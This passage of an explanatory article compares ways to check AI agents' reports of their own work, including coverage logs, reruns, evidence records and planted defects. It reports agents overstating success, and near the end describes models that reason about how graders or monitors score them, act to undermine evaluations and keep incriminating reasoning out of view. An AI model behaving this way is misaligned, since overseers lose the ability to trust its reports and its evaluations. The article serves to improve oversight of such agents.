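The verifiers rejected every answer only when they had the missing facts and had to judge whether the answer was correct. That shows they could recognise these errors, but the 46 answers came from just two kinds of defect, and Jeffries doesn't claim that the result applies to others. Somebody also has to supply the missing facts, and that person would need to know that the search had stopped at 20 documents and could then fix the tool's output instead.

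Better wording didn't solve every problem. In the archive, almost every document number was also the number of an unrelated page scan, so an agent that used the wrong kind of number got a working link to the wrong item. With the numbers labelled, verifiers still accepted such errors in 14 of 30 judgments, down from 18. Jeffries recommends that the software enforce the difference between the two kinds of number. The same applies to a contract review in which "Schedule 4" exists in both the old draft and the new one, since a reference can open a real schedule in the wrong draft.

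### What each test can establish

Four methods can test an agent's claims, and each of them leaves something open.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage log | Which text reached the agent | Whether the agent noticed or compared anything |
| Rerunning the check | The result on the version tested | Whether the check is relevant to the conclusion |
| Tying each claim to a record | Whether the check ran, on which version, and with what result | Anything the record omits or misstates |
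| Planted defects | How often the reviewer finds defects of that kind | Whether a particular document has other defects |

A coverage log is usually the easiest of these to check. Someone with no knowledge of contract law can use it to disprove, within seconds, a claim that the agent read all 20 schedules. But an agent that opened all 20 may still have missed every conflict between them. Logs count as evidence only if the agent cannot alter them. Even then, a log can be inaccurate, because a tool can write a misleading message into it, as the archive's search tool did.

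Rerunning a check on the final version is the best way to deal with a misread or outdated result. If the cross-reference program passes on the final draft, it no longer matters much whether the agent ran it on an earlier one. But rerunning the 19-millisecond plugin test would only have produced another pass. The developer needed a test that started the real program.

Some checks are also impossible to repeat. In the study of work reports, researchers couldn't restore the developers' original environments from the transcripts. Luo's group got a usable result from 98% of its attempts to replay an agent's work, because the tasks ran in environments built for testing. If the check is another model's opinion, a second run may give a different verdict.

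Tying claims to records is easiest if the agent does it while writing the report. The study of work reports proposes that the agent give, with each claim of success, the version it concerns, the test conditions, the supporting record and whatever remains untested. The agent could have reported that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a simulated client and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. A reader could then see what to test next. The researchers haven't tested whether this changes what readers do.

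Such a rule could also lead agents to claim too little. An agent that withdrew its whole report about the seven tooltips would avoid a false claim, but the developer would no longer know which changes it had made. The researchers therefore suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. They also warn that training agents against an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it.

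Planted defects can reveal problems that no log would show, such as an agent that opens every file and notices nothing. A company could regularly insert known errors into copies of its contracts, send them through the usual review and count how many come back. But the results are hard to interpret for any single document. Suppose somebody plants one defect in each of four randomly chosen schedules out of 20, and an agent opens only 12 schedules. The chance that all four defects are in schedules it opened is

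12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18 × 9/17 ≈ 10%

So the agent will very probably miss at least one of the four defects, but an agent that reads everything may miss one too. In OverclaimBench, agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects whose evidence they had read in full. At that rate, an agent that read everything would find all four only about 48% of the time (0.832⁴ ≈ 0.479).

Over 25 such contracts, with 100 planted defects in all, a reviewer that reads each contract in full would find about 83 and the agent that opens 12 schedules would find about 50, which is a clear difference. A coverage log would have shown the unopened schedules on the first contract. Planted defects are therefore less useful for verifying one report than for monitoring a reviewer over time, to see whether a new model or a changed prompt has made it worse.

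Tests with planted errors work only if the reviewer treats them like any other job. OpenAI's system card describes cases in which a model reasons about how a grader will score or monitor its work, and some in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation. An agent that recognised a planted error could take more care with that document than it normally does. Checking the agent's written reasoning may not be enough to detect this, since OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there.
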